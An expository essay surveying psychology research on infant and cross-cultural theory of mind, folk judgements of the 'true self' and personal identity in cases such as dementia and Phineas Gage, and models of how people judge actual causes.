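Reviewers approved the design before the researchers collected the data, so publication did not depend on a positive result. *Child Development* was reviewing the paper in June 2025, according to a thesis by one of the researchers, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025). Lancaster University's repository still listed the paper as a preprint in February 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

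Other experiments give good evidence that toddlers have some concept of what another person knows. In 2003, Michael Tomasello and Katharina Haberl had an adult play with two toys and leave the room while an infant played with a third. When the adult returned and asked excitedly for "that one", infants of 12 and 18 months tended to hand over the toy the adult had not yet seen. Zimmer reports that 27-month-olds also prefer speakers who "know" where something is to those who "think" they do.

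Toddlers may instead understand that a person can know or not know something, but not that a person can believe something false. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that a child could pass some infant tests by tracking only whether a person knows where an object is. The ManyBabies team mentions the related argument that the tests that replicate are the ones a child could pass this way. This is a reasonable account of the earlier studies, but it predicts that toddlers should have passed ManyBabies 2.

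The remaining possible explanation is the measure itself. The method had some promise, since the films worked for adults and toddlers in the pilots anticipated the chaser's path. But those toddlers did not have to follow a runaway that hides twice and a chaser that leaves and returns, as toddlers in the main study did. Before collecting data, the researchers wrote that a negative result would not show that toddlers lack the ability, because they had designed the scenes to match a later study of false belief rather than to be as simple as possible. They also excluded more than a third of the toddlers they tested. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) conclude from a decade of ManyBabies projects that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods.

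Woo (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers prefer a character who tried to help someone get a toy but failed because of a false belief about where it was. That would mean they judge the character by its intention rather than the outcome, as adults often do when they assign blame. But the test relies on toddlers choosing the character they like better, and ManyBabies 4 found no preference for helpers in infants who watched the hill films. There is fair evidence that children track what others have seen by about age two and good evidence that they understand false belief at around four, but the claim that infants understand false belief remains unproven.

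### Different societies, different ages

Even the age of four is an average over a few rich countries. At 44 months, when American children get half the answers right, Wellman and colleagues estimate 69% for Australian children and 40% for Japanese children. Performance improved with age at the same rate everywhere, which puts Australian children about nine months ahead of American children and Japanese children about four months behind. Liu (2008) found that Chinese and North American children improved with age in the same way, but the age of success differed between communities by two years or more.

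Researchers have used different versions of the test in different places, which could create such gaps. Tara Callaghan and colleagues therefore used one procedure in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand. An adult hid a toy under a bowl and left, the child moved it to another bowl, and a second adult asked where the first would look for the toy. In 2005 they reported that children in all five places began to pass at about age five.

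Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble then tested more than 300 children in Samoa and found that most did not pass until about eight. Part of the gap may arise because children in Callaghan's test, unlike theirs, moved the toy themselves. In the meta-analysis, moving the toy raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.96, about as much as being seven months older, which leaves more than two years of the gap unexplained.

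Many Samoan adults say that nobody can know what is in another person's heart, and anthropologists have recorded similar statements in Papua New Guinea and elsewhere in the Pacific. Samoan children may hear fewer guesses about what people think, and so take longer to learn to make them. Or they may understand Maxi's mistake but think it rude or pointless to say what is in his head. The test cannot distinguish between these possibilities. What the adults say does not show that they lack the concept of a hidden thought, because calling someone's thoughts hidden assumes that he has some.

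The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss made a similar distinction in 1938. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, he argued that something like a self is present everywhere, though people do not always express it with words such as "me" or "I".

A single test also measures only a small part of what children understand about minds, so Wellman and others gave children five tasks of increasing difficulty. The task on differing opinions does not require children to understand false beliefs, because nobody in the story knows the truth. American and Australian children usually mastered the tasks in the same order, but a 2006 study found a different order among Chinese children. Ameneh Shahaeian and colleagues found the Chinese order among Iranian children in 2011.

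| What the child understands | United States and Australia | China and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| People can want different things | 1st | 1st |
| People can have different opinions | 2nd | 3rd |
| Someone who has not looked may not know | 3rd | 2nd |
| People can have false beliefs | 4th | 4th |
| People can hide what they feel | 5th | 5th |

The researchers suggest that Chinese and Iranian parents put more weight on learning from knowledgeable people, while American and Australian parents encourage children to express their own opinions. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not observe what the parents said. Children in all four countries reach the same last step, the one the wife needs in order to wonder about her husband's smile.

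### Words for thoughts

There is better evidence that language matters. Deaf children who grow up with signing parents pass false-belief tests at about the usual age, while those whose hearing parents learn to sign late, or not at all, are often years behind.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language began to develop in the late 1970s. The first people to use it had few signs for mental states, and younger signers had more. In a test that used pictures and required little language, the older group did worse at understanding false beliefs. Two years later, they had learned more mental-state signs and their scores had improved. The groups were small, and the older signers may also have gained from spending more time with the younger ones. Still, adults who want things and infer what others want can apparently go a long time without reliably using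 false beliefs to explain what people do.

In 1991, Jeremy Avis and Paul Harris tested Baka children from a hunter-gatherer community in Cameroon. An adult who was cooking wild mango kernels went away, and the child took the food out of the pot and hid it. Most of the five-year-olds said that the man would go to the empty pot, and that he would feel happy before he lifted the lid and sad afterwards. The food was gone in both cases, so the children had worked out his feelings from what he believed.

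Smith-Flores and Feigenson (2021), in *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions*, found that preschoolers can also represent one person's false belief about how another person feels. A child with this ability can understand not only that a husband is hiding his mood, but that his wife is wrong about it.

### Who can feel

Many values concern experience more than belief. People want others not to be in pain, and some extend this concern to dogs, frogs or fetuses. To do so, they need some idea of what these beings can feel.

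Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked more than 2,000 people to compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, a robot and God, on capacities such as hunger, fear, memory and self-control. The capacities formed two groups that each varied together across the characters. The researchers called one group experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and joy, and the other agency, which included planning, memory and self-control. People thought a baby had a lot of experience and little agency, and God the reverse. They were more reluctant to harm characters they thought had more experience, and they thought characters with more agency were more deserving of punishment. These are correlations across thirteen very different characters, and people have many reasons besides its capacity for experience not to want to harm a baby.

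The two dimensions are the researchers' summary of the ratings. Kara Weisman and colleagues asked American adults about a wider range of abilities and looked at which answers went together when people judged a single being. They found three groups, which they labelled body, heart and mind. Emotions, which Gray and colleagues had grouped with hunger and pain, now formed a group with social abilities. *The development of conceptual representations of mental life*, Weisman's dissertation, extended the method to American children aged four to nine.

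Weisman then led a study of 711 adults and 693 children, aged 6 to 12, in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, as part of the Mind and Spirit Project. Participants answered questions such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. In every country, among both adults and children, answers about abilities such as remembering formed one group and answers about sensations such as hunger formed another. People who thought a being could get hungry did not necessarily think it could remember.

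Groups of participants differed in whether they treated love, pride and other social emotions as part of the body, part of the mind, or a third category. This could affect how people treat animals. For example, two people might agree that cows feel pain and cannot reason. The one who groups emotions with bodily feelings may conclude that a cow also grieves for its calf, while the one who groups them with thought may doubt it. They would then disagree about taking the calf away, even if both wanted to prevent grief.

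People also agree to some extent about when these abilities develop. In a study covered in the Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow*, participants in six countries thought that perception develops early in life and reflection later. One of the researchers cautioned that six countries are too few to show that these beliefs are universal.

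### Shared variables and learned ones

Wanting, knowing by having seen, and bodily feeling look like the most widely shared variables. In every society where researchers have given children the series of five tasks, children understand differences in desire first, and people in all five countries in Weisman's study separated sensation from thought. False belief probably belongs on the list too, because older children in very different societies come to understand it, but they need more help from other people to do so. The age at which children first understand it differs by years, and evidence from Nicaraguan signers suggests that adults without words for thoughts may use the concept unreliably.

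How people classify emotions and how readily they talk about what others think depend much more on upbringing. People almost anywhere are therefore likely to understand the wish that a stranger not be in pain, but the wish that he not be humiliated may be harder to translate, because people differ over whether humiliation belongs with pain, with thought or with neither.

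## The true self and staying the same person

A woman whose husband had frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front of the brain, said it was as if a different person had crawled into his skin. Families of people with dementia often wonder whether their relative is still the same person. Their answer may affect how they treat the relative and whether they think the relative's earlier written wishes still apply.

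The wife could be asking about numerical identity (whether there has been one man throughout), similarity (how much he resembles the man he was), or his true self (the part of him that she regards as who he really is). A baby and the adult it becomes are the same person but hardly alike, and identical twins are two people despite being very alike. A man who stops drinking after twenty years may be quite unlike his former self, yet his sister may say that he is finally himself.

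### Conscience and memory

Many philosophers since John Locke have tied personal identity to memory. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) tested whether ordinary people do too. In one study, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs part of his brain replaced after a car crash. In one version he thinks and acts as before. In each of the others he loses one thing: his ability to recognise objects, his desires, his memories or his moral conscience. Participants rated how much they agreed that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

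Other participants imagined a pill that changes one trait, a soul that moves into a new body, or a friend they had not seen for 40 years. The table gives average ratings, which are higher for traits that people tied more closely to who the person is.

| What changes or moves | Jim's injury (1–7) | Pill (0–100%) | Soul in a new body (1–7) | Old friend (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 4.8 | 61% | 4.7 | 62% |
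| Personality | – | 52% | – | 45% |
| Memories | 3.7 | 39% | 4.2 | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 3.7 | 40% | 4.1 | 31% |
| Perception | 2.7 | 38% | 2.4 | 30% |

In a fifth study, 118 people imagined that someone's true self had survived reincarnation, and chose which of two traits was more likely to have survived with it. They chose every moral trait more often than any non-moral trait. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings and wholesomeness in 59%, compared with 47% for creativity and 38% for intelligence.

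Memories mattered more when they concerned other people. Participants thought a pill that removed cherished memories of time with one's parents would change a person by 53%, compared with 22% for a pill that removed memories of commuting. They put the change at 69% for losing the ability to recognise loved ones and 19% for losing the ability to recognise celebrities. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that the more people expected a change to affect relationships, the more they thought it would change who someone was.

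Moral traits might matter only because they affect so much else about a person. Chen (2017) argues that no single type of feature is most important, and that people's idea of a person depends most on whichever features they think are linked to the most others. Strohminger and Nichols found that changes to attention, planning and learning, which affect nearly everything a person does, counted for only 38%. This is evidence against the idea that traits matter because of their wide effects, but it does not test Chen's account, because the researchers did not ask participants which traits they thought caused which.

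### Patients and their relatives

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) studied real patients instead of imaginary brain transplants. It surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' wives or husbands, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others' feelings, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which impairs memory, and 58 had ALS, which mainly impairs movement.

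| Question | ALS | Alzheimer's | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1–5) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Does the patient seem like a stranger? (1–4) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily life? (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The three diseases impaired daily life about equally, so severity does not explain why relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia reported the most change in identity. Even so, when asked whether the patient was still the same person underneath, these relatives answered at the middle of the scale on average, so most had apparently not concluded that the patient was gone.

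The researchers then estimated how strongly each symptom predicted a change in perceived identity when the others stayed constant. For every standard deviation of moral change, perceived identity changed by 0.73 standard deviations. The figure was 0.15 for language problems and close to zero for memory loss. Strohminger and Nichols concluded that memory loss had no measurable effect. But among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimate for memory was 0.28, about half the estimate for moral change. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but a moderate effect could easily miss significance in a group of 114.

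The answers also predicted how the relationship had fared. Moral change had a total effect of 0.59 on how much the relationship had deteriorated. Its effect on perceived identity was 0.75, and the effect of perceived identity on the relationship was 0.70, so the indirect effect was 0.75 × 0.70, or about 0.53. Moral change had almost no direct effect, so on this model the marriage suffers because the husband no longer seems to be himself.

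The causes could also run the other way. A wife whose marriage has gone bad may judge her husband's character more harshly and feel that she no longer knows him. The researchers fitted a model in which the relationship came first and found weaker links, but a single survey that asks one person about everything at once can't show which came first. The ratings also don't measure how the patient sees himself. According to the British Psychological Society's *The self is not entirely lost in dementia* (2019), a review led by Muireann Irish disputes the assumption that there can be no self without memory.

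### Changes for better and worse

In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about others whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that a change came from the person's true self if it was morally good. On issues that divide American liberals and conservatives, their answers depended on their own politics. In one story, a man called Mark believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the attraction belonged to his true self. If Mark starts dating men, his liberal and conservative friends may therefore disagree about whether he has discovered or betrayed himself.

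People apparently do not just attribute good changes to a deep self and bad ones to a superficial self. *Reply to decision letter #372*, part of the published review of a replication with about 800 people, reports almost the same "surface self" ratings for good and bad changes (47.4 and 47.6) and higher ratings for morally neutral ones (54.3).

The direction of a change also affects whether people say that someone is the same person. *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (Tobia, 2015) starts from the case of the railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848 and whose friends said he was "no longer Gage". Of the 140 participants, one group read that a kind Phineas became cruel, and another that a cruel Phineas became kind. Participants then gave their view on a scale from 1 (strong agreement that he was the same person) to 7 (strong agreement that the old Phineas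 no longer existed). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The difference was modest, and both averages were on the "same person" side of the midpoint of 4.

Tobia's second experiment used a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document that will give his land to the peasants, and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he asks. Years later he asks. Participants who read this were less sure that he was the same man, and so able to release her from the promise, than those who read about an anti-socialist who later wanted to give his land away (3.63 against 2.85). Tobia treats the first change as a deterioration and the second as an improvement, but a reader who disapproves of giving away estates might judge them the opposite way.

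### Pessimists, Buddhists and hamsters

In a separate 2018 study, De Freitas and others found that even Americans with a low opinion of humanity in general believed that everyone is good deep down. They also found effects of similar size in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Three countries outside the United States are a small sample, but the belief evidently does not depend on an individualist culture. Strohminger (2018), in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, points to a similar idea in Hinduism and Jainism, where the atman, the part of a person that passes from one life to the next, is above all a moral centre.

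The belief does vary with a person's own character. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral traits less extra weight, or none, when they judge whether someone is still the same person.

Buddhists are a harder test, because their tradition denies that anyone has a lasting self. Nichols, Strohminger and two colleagues (2018) compared Tibetan monks with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. The monks denied most strongly that the self continues over time. Yet they feared death more than any other group did, and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. The researchers had expected them to fear death less and be more generous, since a person who does not think his future self is really him has less reason to favour it. Monks may simply think about death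 more than other people do, but their answers suggest that a person can reject the idea of a lasting self and still have fears and wishes that depend on it.

Tibetans also seem to rely on a continuing mind when they identify a reincarnated leader. Strohminger and Nichols mention that the search for the 14th Dalai Lama included a test of whether a child could pick out objects that had belonged to the previous one, which only someone with his memories should be able to do.

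Children connect memories with a particular individual too. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds a live hamster that a machine had apparently copied. The children thought the copy had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. They were also more willing to believe that the machine had copied events recorded by a digital camera than the hamster's memories. A camera's recordings are hidden from view too, so invisibility alone does not explain the answers. When the original had a name, children thought even fewer of its memories had passed to the copy.

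The hamster experiments show that children think copying an individual's body does not copy everything that makes it that individual. They do not show whether children give morality as much weight as adults do.

### The similarity objection

Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, object that many of these experiments measure similarity and so reveal little about how people think about personal identity. Suppose Bob is generous and kind to animals at 20, then becomes a thief who kicks dogs. People may say he is not the same person, but they mean that he has changed a great deal. They still think he is the same individual, with the same birthday. Strohminger and Nichols invited this reading in two of their questions by asking how much a person would change, from 0% to 100%.

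De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity cannot explain why people more readily say Bob is the same person when he goes from cruel to kind than when he goes from kind to cruel, since he changes equally in both cases. In their data, belief in a good essence accounted for judgements of identity, but ratings of similarity did not. They add that relatives of brain-damaged patients mean it literally when they say someone has gone, and that passports follow legal identity, which belongs to a body with a continuous history. They also argue that people treat moral goodness much as they treat the essence of a kind, as inborn, stable and hidden.

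In their reply, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept that people believe in a good true self (an effect Bloom helped to discover) and that this belief explains the asymmetry. But they argue that a person's most important feature need not be the one that keeps him in existence: people may think that kindness is the most important thing about Bob without thinking that he would cease to exist if he lost it. They compare "no longer Gage" to "I'm just not myself today". They add that if surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would give the result a new legal identity, which we never do for someone who has merely become wicked. They allow that people may think severe dementia ends a person while the body lives on.

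To address this dispute, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues ran a dissociation test in *One—But Not the Same*. They repeated Tobia's experiment and part of Strohminger and Nichols's, asking the original questions about sameness and also how many people the story described, apart from minor characters. Someone who thinks the old Phineas has died and another man has taken his place should answer "two".

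| Story | Rating (1 = same person, 7 = not) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Phineas becomes kind | 2.65 | 93% |
| Phineas becomes cruel | 3.32 | 92% |
| Jim is unchanged | 1.93 | 86% |
| Jim has no memories | 2.73 | 91% |
| Jim has no conscience | 3.22 | 93% |

The ratings changed with the story much as they had before, though the gap between losing memory and losing conscience was no longer significant. The number of people participants counted hardly changed. Participants also agreed that the man after the accident had been born where the story said Phineas or Jim grew up. De Freitas and colleagues could say that a birthplace belongs to the body, but it is harder to explain why someone who thinks a person has disappeared would count only one person.

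Finlay and Starmans later ran four experiments with 2,446 people. They first used simple objects to illustrate the difference between being very similar and being the same individual, then asked which idea applied when a person changed. The earlier results turned out to be mostly judgements of similarity. However, most participants said that someone became a different individual when another person's whole brain or soul replaced his own. A substantial minority disagreed, perhaps because they thought having the same body was enough to remain the same individual.

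The evidence on numerical identity favours Starmans and Bloom, but similarity alone does not explain why improvement and deterioration differ. Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* offers an explanation that fits both findings. People say that a physics professor who ignores all evidence against her theory is a scientist in one sense but, ultimately, not truly a scientist. They may likewise think that the cruel man is obviously Phineas, and could still draw money from Phineas's bank account, yet is not truly Phineas. On this view, a person can fall short of the ideals that people take to define him. If people think that Phineas is fundamentally about kindness, they can think he becomes more truly Phineas by becoming kinder. Similarity cannot explain this, because nothing can resemble Phineas more than he resembles himself.

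The wife can therefore know that she has been married to the same man throughout and still feel that she has lost him, because her grief depends on a different hidden variable.

### Whose values count

Suppose Mark's liberal sister and conservative father both want him to be true to himself. His sister would be satisfied if he dated men, and his father would be satisfied if he didn't. Each thinks that what would fulfill this wish depends only on Mark, but it also depends on their own values.

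Mark's relatives may both believe that there is a fact about his true self and that the other is wrong about it. Poth, in *The psychology behind "Just be yourself"*, notes that many psychologists doubt that true selves exist. If those psychologists are right, a helper cannot settle the disagreement by finding Mark's true self. The helper can still ask what Mark wants and what each relative cares about, such as Mark's happiness, his honesty or his place in the church. These things exist even if true selves don't, and a dissociation test could separate them. For example, the helper could ask the sister whether she would still want Mark to date men if he had thought it over carefully and would be happier single.

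People judging someone's true self disagree less about traits that almost everyone admires. Heiphetz and colleagues found that changes to widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, affected judgments of identity more than changes to controversial ones, such as those about abortion. A family will usually agree that a husband's kindness was part of his true self, but their agreement doesn't show that he would have said so. If dementia makes a proud, distant man gentle and affectionate, his children may feel that his true self has come out, though he might have been appalled by the change.

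This problem affects advance directives, which state how people want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Tobia (2016), in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, found in an experiment that the direction of a change also affected people's ethical judgements about such cases. If a directive binds only the person who wrote it, and people think decline produces someone else, the directive lapses just when it should take effect. A commentator in the *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's paper objects that if directives do not apply to people who are "no longer themselves", they never apply. Another, Jennifer Rowe, suggests that people might judge Gage to be the same man if he knew about the changes in his character and embraced them.

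Parfit's nobleman tells his wife to judge by the ideals he held at the time of the promise. If a patient left no such instructions, his relatives can look for evidence of what he valued while he was well, and separate it from what they liked best in him. They still have to decide how much that evidence should count against what he seems to want now, and no finding about how people judge identity settles that.

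## Who caused the outcome, and why people care

A man falls down a flight of stairs and dies while his brother is in the house. He may have slipped, his brother may have noticed that the carpet was loose and said nothing, or his brother may have pushed him. The man dies in each case, but his family and a court will want to know which it was, and it will matter to the brother for the rest of his life.

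People who cared only about how things end up would find all three deaths equally bad. The deaths differ in their causes, which a visitor who finds the body cannot see. An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome, whereas a general cause produces outcomes of that type. For example, loose carpets cause falls, but a particular loose carpet may not have caused a particular fall.

### Seeing one thing cause another

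*Causal events enter awareness faster than non-causal events* recounts the philosopher David Hume's argument that we observe one event following another and only infer that the first caused the second. On this view, even someone who watched the push would only have inferred that it caused what followed.

In the 1940s, the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte showed people a black square that moved until it touched a red square and stopped. The red square then moved off at once, at the same speed and in the same direction. According to *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, a registered replication of his work, he reported that people saw the black square launch the red one. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons* notes that the impression disappears if there is a gap in time or space between the two movements.

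Michotte concluded that we sometimes see causation directly. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* compares this to seeing a triangle when only its three corners are drawn. But the squares in Michotte's display didn't launch each other. He had only arranged for them to move in sequence. Because an observer can have a vivid impression of a cause that does not exist, the cause is still a hidden variable, though the mind fills it in quickly and without effort.

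Infants may also perceive causation when one object hits another and launches it. Newborns prefer to watch launches over some similar displays, although they may just like continuous movement. Leslie and Keeble's experiment with six-month-olds is better evidence. They showed infants either a launch or a similar film in which the second object moved only after a delay, then played the film in reverse. Reversal changed the direction and order of movement equally in both films, but it swapped cause and effect only in the launch, and infants regained more interest when the launch was reversed. *Infants Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, Li and Carey, 2022) cites the experiment as evidence that infants of this age understand a good deal about causation by contact.

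Slightly older infants distinguish between kinds of cause. If the red square moves off much faster than the black one arrived, adults see the black square as triggering the movement, the way a touch sets off a mousetrap, rather than supplying all of it. Kominsky (2017) found that infants of seven to nine months are sensitive to this difference.

### What would have happened otherwise

The launching displays have only one candidate cause, and it always touches its target. In more complicated cases, the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg and his colleagues think people compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a model and tests it with films of colliding billiard balls.

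Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, a person imagines the scene without A. The surer she is that B would have missed, the more strongly she should say that A caused it to go in. In symbols,

W = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(A))

Here S is everything that happened, e is the outcome, and e′ is what the outcome would have been without A. Nobody knows exactly where B would have gone without A, so the model simulates that path 1,000 times with small random changes of direction. In one film B missed the gate, but it went through in 572 of the simulations. The model therefore gives a probability of about 57% that A prevented B from going through.

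According to other theories, a cause is whatever passes force to its effect, and identifying it doesn't require imagining alternatives. To test these theories, the researchers made pairs of films in which the balls moved identically. In one film, a brick blocked the path B would have taken if A had not hit it. In the other, the brick was out of the way. Neither ball touched the brick in either film.

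Gerstenberg's slides give average ratings from a 2014 version of this experiment. When B went through the gate but would have missed without A, people agreed that A caused it to go through (86.7). When B would have gone through anyway, they mostly disagreed (18.6). When B missed, people agreed that A prevented it from going through if it would otherwise have done so (89.7), and disagreed if it would have missed anyway (9.0). In the 2021 paper, 82 people judged 18 films, and their average causal judgements correlated at 0.95 with judgements about what would have happened without A.

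That correlation was higher among people who had answered the "what if" questions first (0.99 against 0.92), so some of them may have learned from the questions how to think about the films. *Eye-tracking causality* (Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by recording eye movements. People who had to say what caused the outcome looked along the path that B would have taken without A, even though nobody had mentioned alternatives to them. People who only had to say whether B had missed the gate mostly watched B. In a later experiment, people judged causes while looking at a blank screen, and their eyes moved much as when they imagined an alternative.

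### Several ways to be a cause

The question of whether the outcome would have happened anyway cannot be the only one. Suppose the brother pushed the man a second before he would have tripped on the carpet and died. Removing the push does not save him, but nobody would say that the push did not kill him. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore add further tests to the "whether" test:

- How: would a small change to the candidate have changed exactly when and where the outcome happened?
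- Sufficient: if the other candidates had been absent, would this one have made the difference?
- Robust: would it still have made the difference if the other candidates had been slightly different?

To test the fuller model, 41 people watched 32 films with two candidate balls and a target, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible each ball was. The researchers estimated how much weight each answer carried:

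rating = 11.0 + D × (29.0 W + 25.3 H + 32.0 S)

W, H and S are now the results of the "whether", "how" and "sufficient" tests. D is the probability that removing the ball would have changed anything, including the timing. Putting the published probabilities into this formula gives the last column of the table.

| What happened | Ball judged | Whether | How | Sufficient | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
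| One ball hit a second, which hit the target | First | 1.00 | Yes | 0.67 | 87 |
| One ball hit a second, which hit the target | Second | 0.34 | Yes | 0 | 46 |
| A ball knocked away another that would have blocked the target | The one that cleared the way | 0.79 | No | 0 | 32 |
| Two balls hit the target, and it needed both | Either | 0.88 | Yes | 0.12 | 66 |
| Two balls hit the target, and one was enough | Either | 0.01 | Yes | 0.99 | 68 |
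| A ball hit the target just before another would have | The one that hit it | 0.23 | Yes | 1.00 | 75 |

The model's ratings correlated at 0.61 with people's when it used only the "whether" test. Adding "how" raised this to 0.82, and adding "sufficient" raised it to 0.87. A rival model with ten visible cues, such as speed and contact, correlated at 0.77. Most of its success came from one cue, whether the ball had passed force to the target, which picks out the same balls as the "how" test. The experiment could not test robustness separately, because in these films it almost always coincided with the "whether" test.

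The last row shows the model's worst failure. Nearly everyone gave the ball that got there first close to the maximum rating, but the model predicts only 75. The researchers suggest that people leave the late ball out when they picture the scene. But people can't be leaving out everything that made no difference to the outcome, because the brick made no difference and still affected their judgements.

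People also disagreed about the ball that cleared the way. Some gave it a high rating and others a very low one, as if the first group cared mainly about whether the outcome depended on the ball and the second about whether force had reached the target. So two relatives could agree about everything that happened on the stairs and still disagree about who caused the death.

### Omissions and normal events

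An omission exerts no force. If the brother had mentioned the carpet, the man would have lived, so his silence passes the "whether" test. But the man would also have lived if the postman had come in and nailed down the carpet, and nobody says the postman killed him. *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, which extends Gerstenberg's model, therefore has to explain which alternatives people consider relevant. The brother's warning is relevant because people expect a brother to say something, whereas they don't expect a postman to repair carpets.

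Expectations affect judgements about ordinary events too. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people blame the match because oxygen is always there. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) reviews evidence that people's judgements about what caused a particular event depend on what they think is normal. An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. In one story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she later has none to take down a message. People were more likely to say that the professor caused the problem if professors were not allowed to take pens.

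Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, explain this by supposing that people imagine a series of cases and think more often of normal ones. Suppose C and A both happened, and so did an outcome E. When a person imagines a case without C, she asks whether E would have failed to happen. When she imagines a case with C, she asks whether E would still have happened if other things had varied. The causal strength of C is her average result:

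strength of C = P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

P(C) is how normal C is. If E needs both events, necessity is 1, because E would not have happened without C, and sufficiency is P(A), because C brings about E only when A happens too. If either event is enough, necessity is 0, because A would have brought about E anyway, and sufficiency is 1. So:

both needed: strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)

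either enough: strength of C = P(C)

Suppose Billy is in the office on 10% of mornings and Suzy on 90%, and one morning both are there and an alarm goes off. If the alarm needs two people, Billy's causal strength is 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99 and Suzy's is 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19, so Billy's presence, the rarer event, is the main cause. If one person is enough, Billy's strength is 0.1 and Suzy's is 0.9, so Suzy's presence is the main cause.

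The formula also explains how one event's normality affects another event's strength as a cause. In a 2015 experiment, a player won a game by tossing heads and rolling a twelve with two dice. Some people read that he needed heads and a roll above 2, and others that he needed heads and a roll above 11. The formula gives the coin toss a strength of 0.99 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, and people did give the toss less credit when the player needed the unlikely roll. When either the toss or the roll was enough to win, the formula gives the toss 0.5 for both thresholds, and people's judgements did not change with the threshold.

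Psychologists already knew that when an outcome requires two events, people pick out the abnormal one as the cause. Icard and colleagues made the new prediction that this reverses when either event is enough, and tested it in two experiments. Each participant read one story and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a particular person or event had caused the outcome.

| Kind of abnormality | Both needed: normal / abnormal | Either enough: normal / abnormal |
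|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule (426 people) | 3.37 / 5.61 | 4.18 / 3.25 |
| Being unlikely (370 people) | 4.58 / 5.58 | 4.67 / 3.89 |

All four differences were significant and in the predicted direction, though those in the last column were smaller, at under one point. The second experiment excluded 110 of its 480 participants for misreading the story.

The formula also predicts that when both events are needed, making C abnormal should matter much more if A is abnormal too. Lowering P(C) from 0.9 to 0.1 raises C's strength from 0.91 to 0.99 if P(A) is 0.9, but from 0.19 to 0.91 if P(A) is 0.1. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested this prediction in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* (2022) and reported the pattern both in a study with 1,000 people about moral rules and in one with 3,000 people about things that work properly or malfunction.

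None of this shows that people really sample imagined cases, or explains how they combine rarity and wrongness into a single measure of normality. Harinen (2017) offers one rival account of the data in *Normal Causes for Normal Effects*, arguing that people match normal effects with normal causes, and that theories in which people always look for the abnormal event lead to systematic mistakes.

### Does blame come first?

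The psychologist Mark Alicke has a simpler explanation for why people pick out the rule-breaker. They want to blame him, so they exaggerate his part in what happened. In his 1992 study, participants read about John, who was speeding home when he hit another car. Some read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. John drove the same way in both stories, but participants were more likely to name him as the main cause of the accident if he wanted to hide cocaine.

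If Alicke is right, "he caused it" is partly a judgment of a person's character, and a wish not to have caused a death is partly a wish not to be at fault. *Following the FAD* draws on a related view, that in everyday speech saying someone caused an outcome is close to saying he is responsible for it. That may reflect how people use the word "cause" more than how they think.

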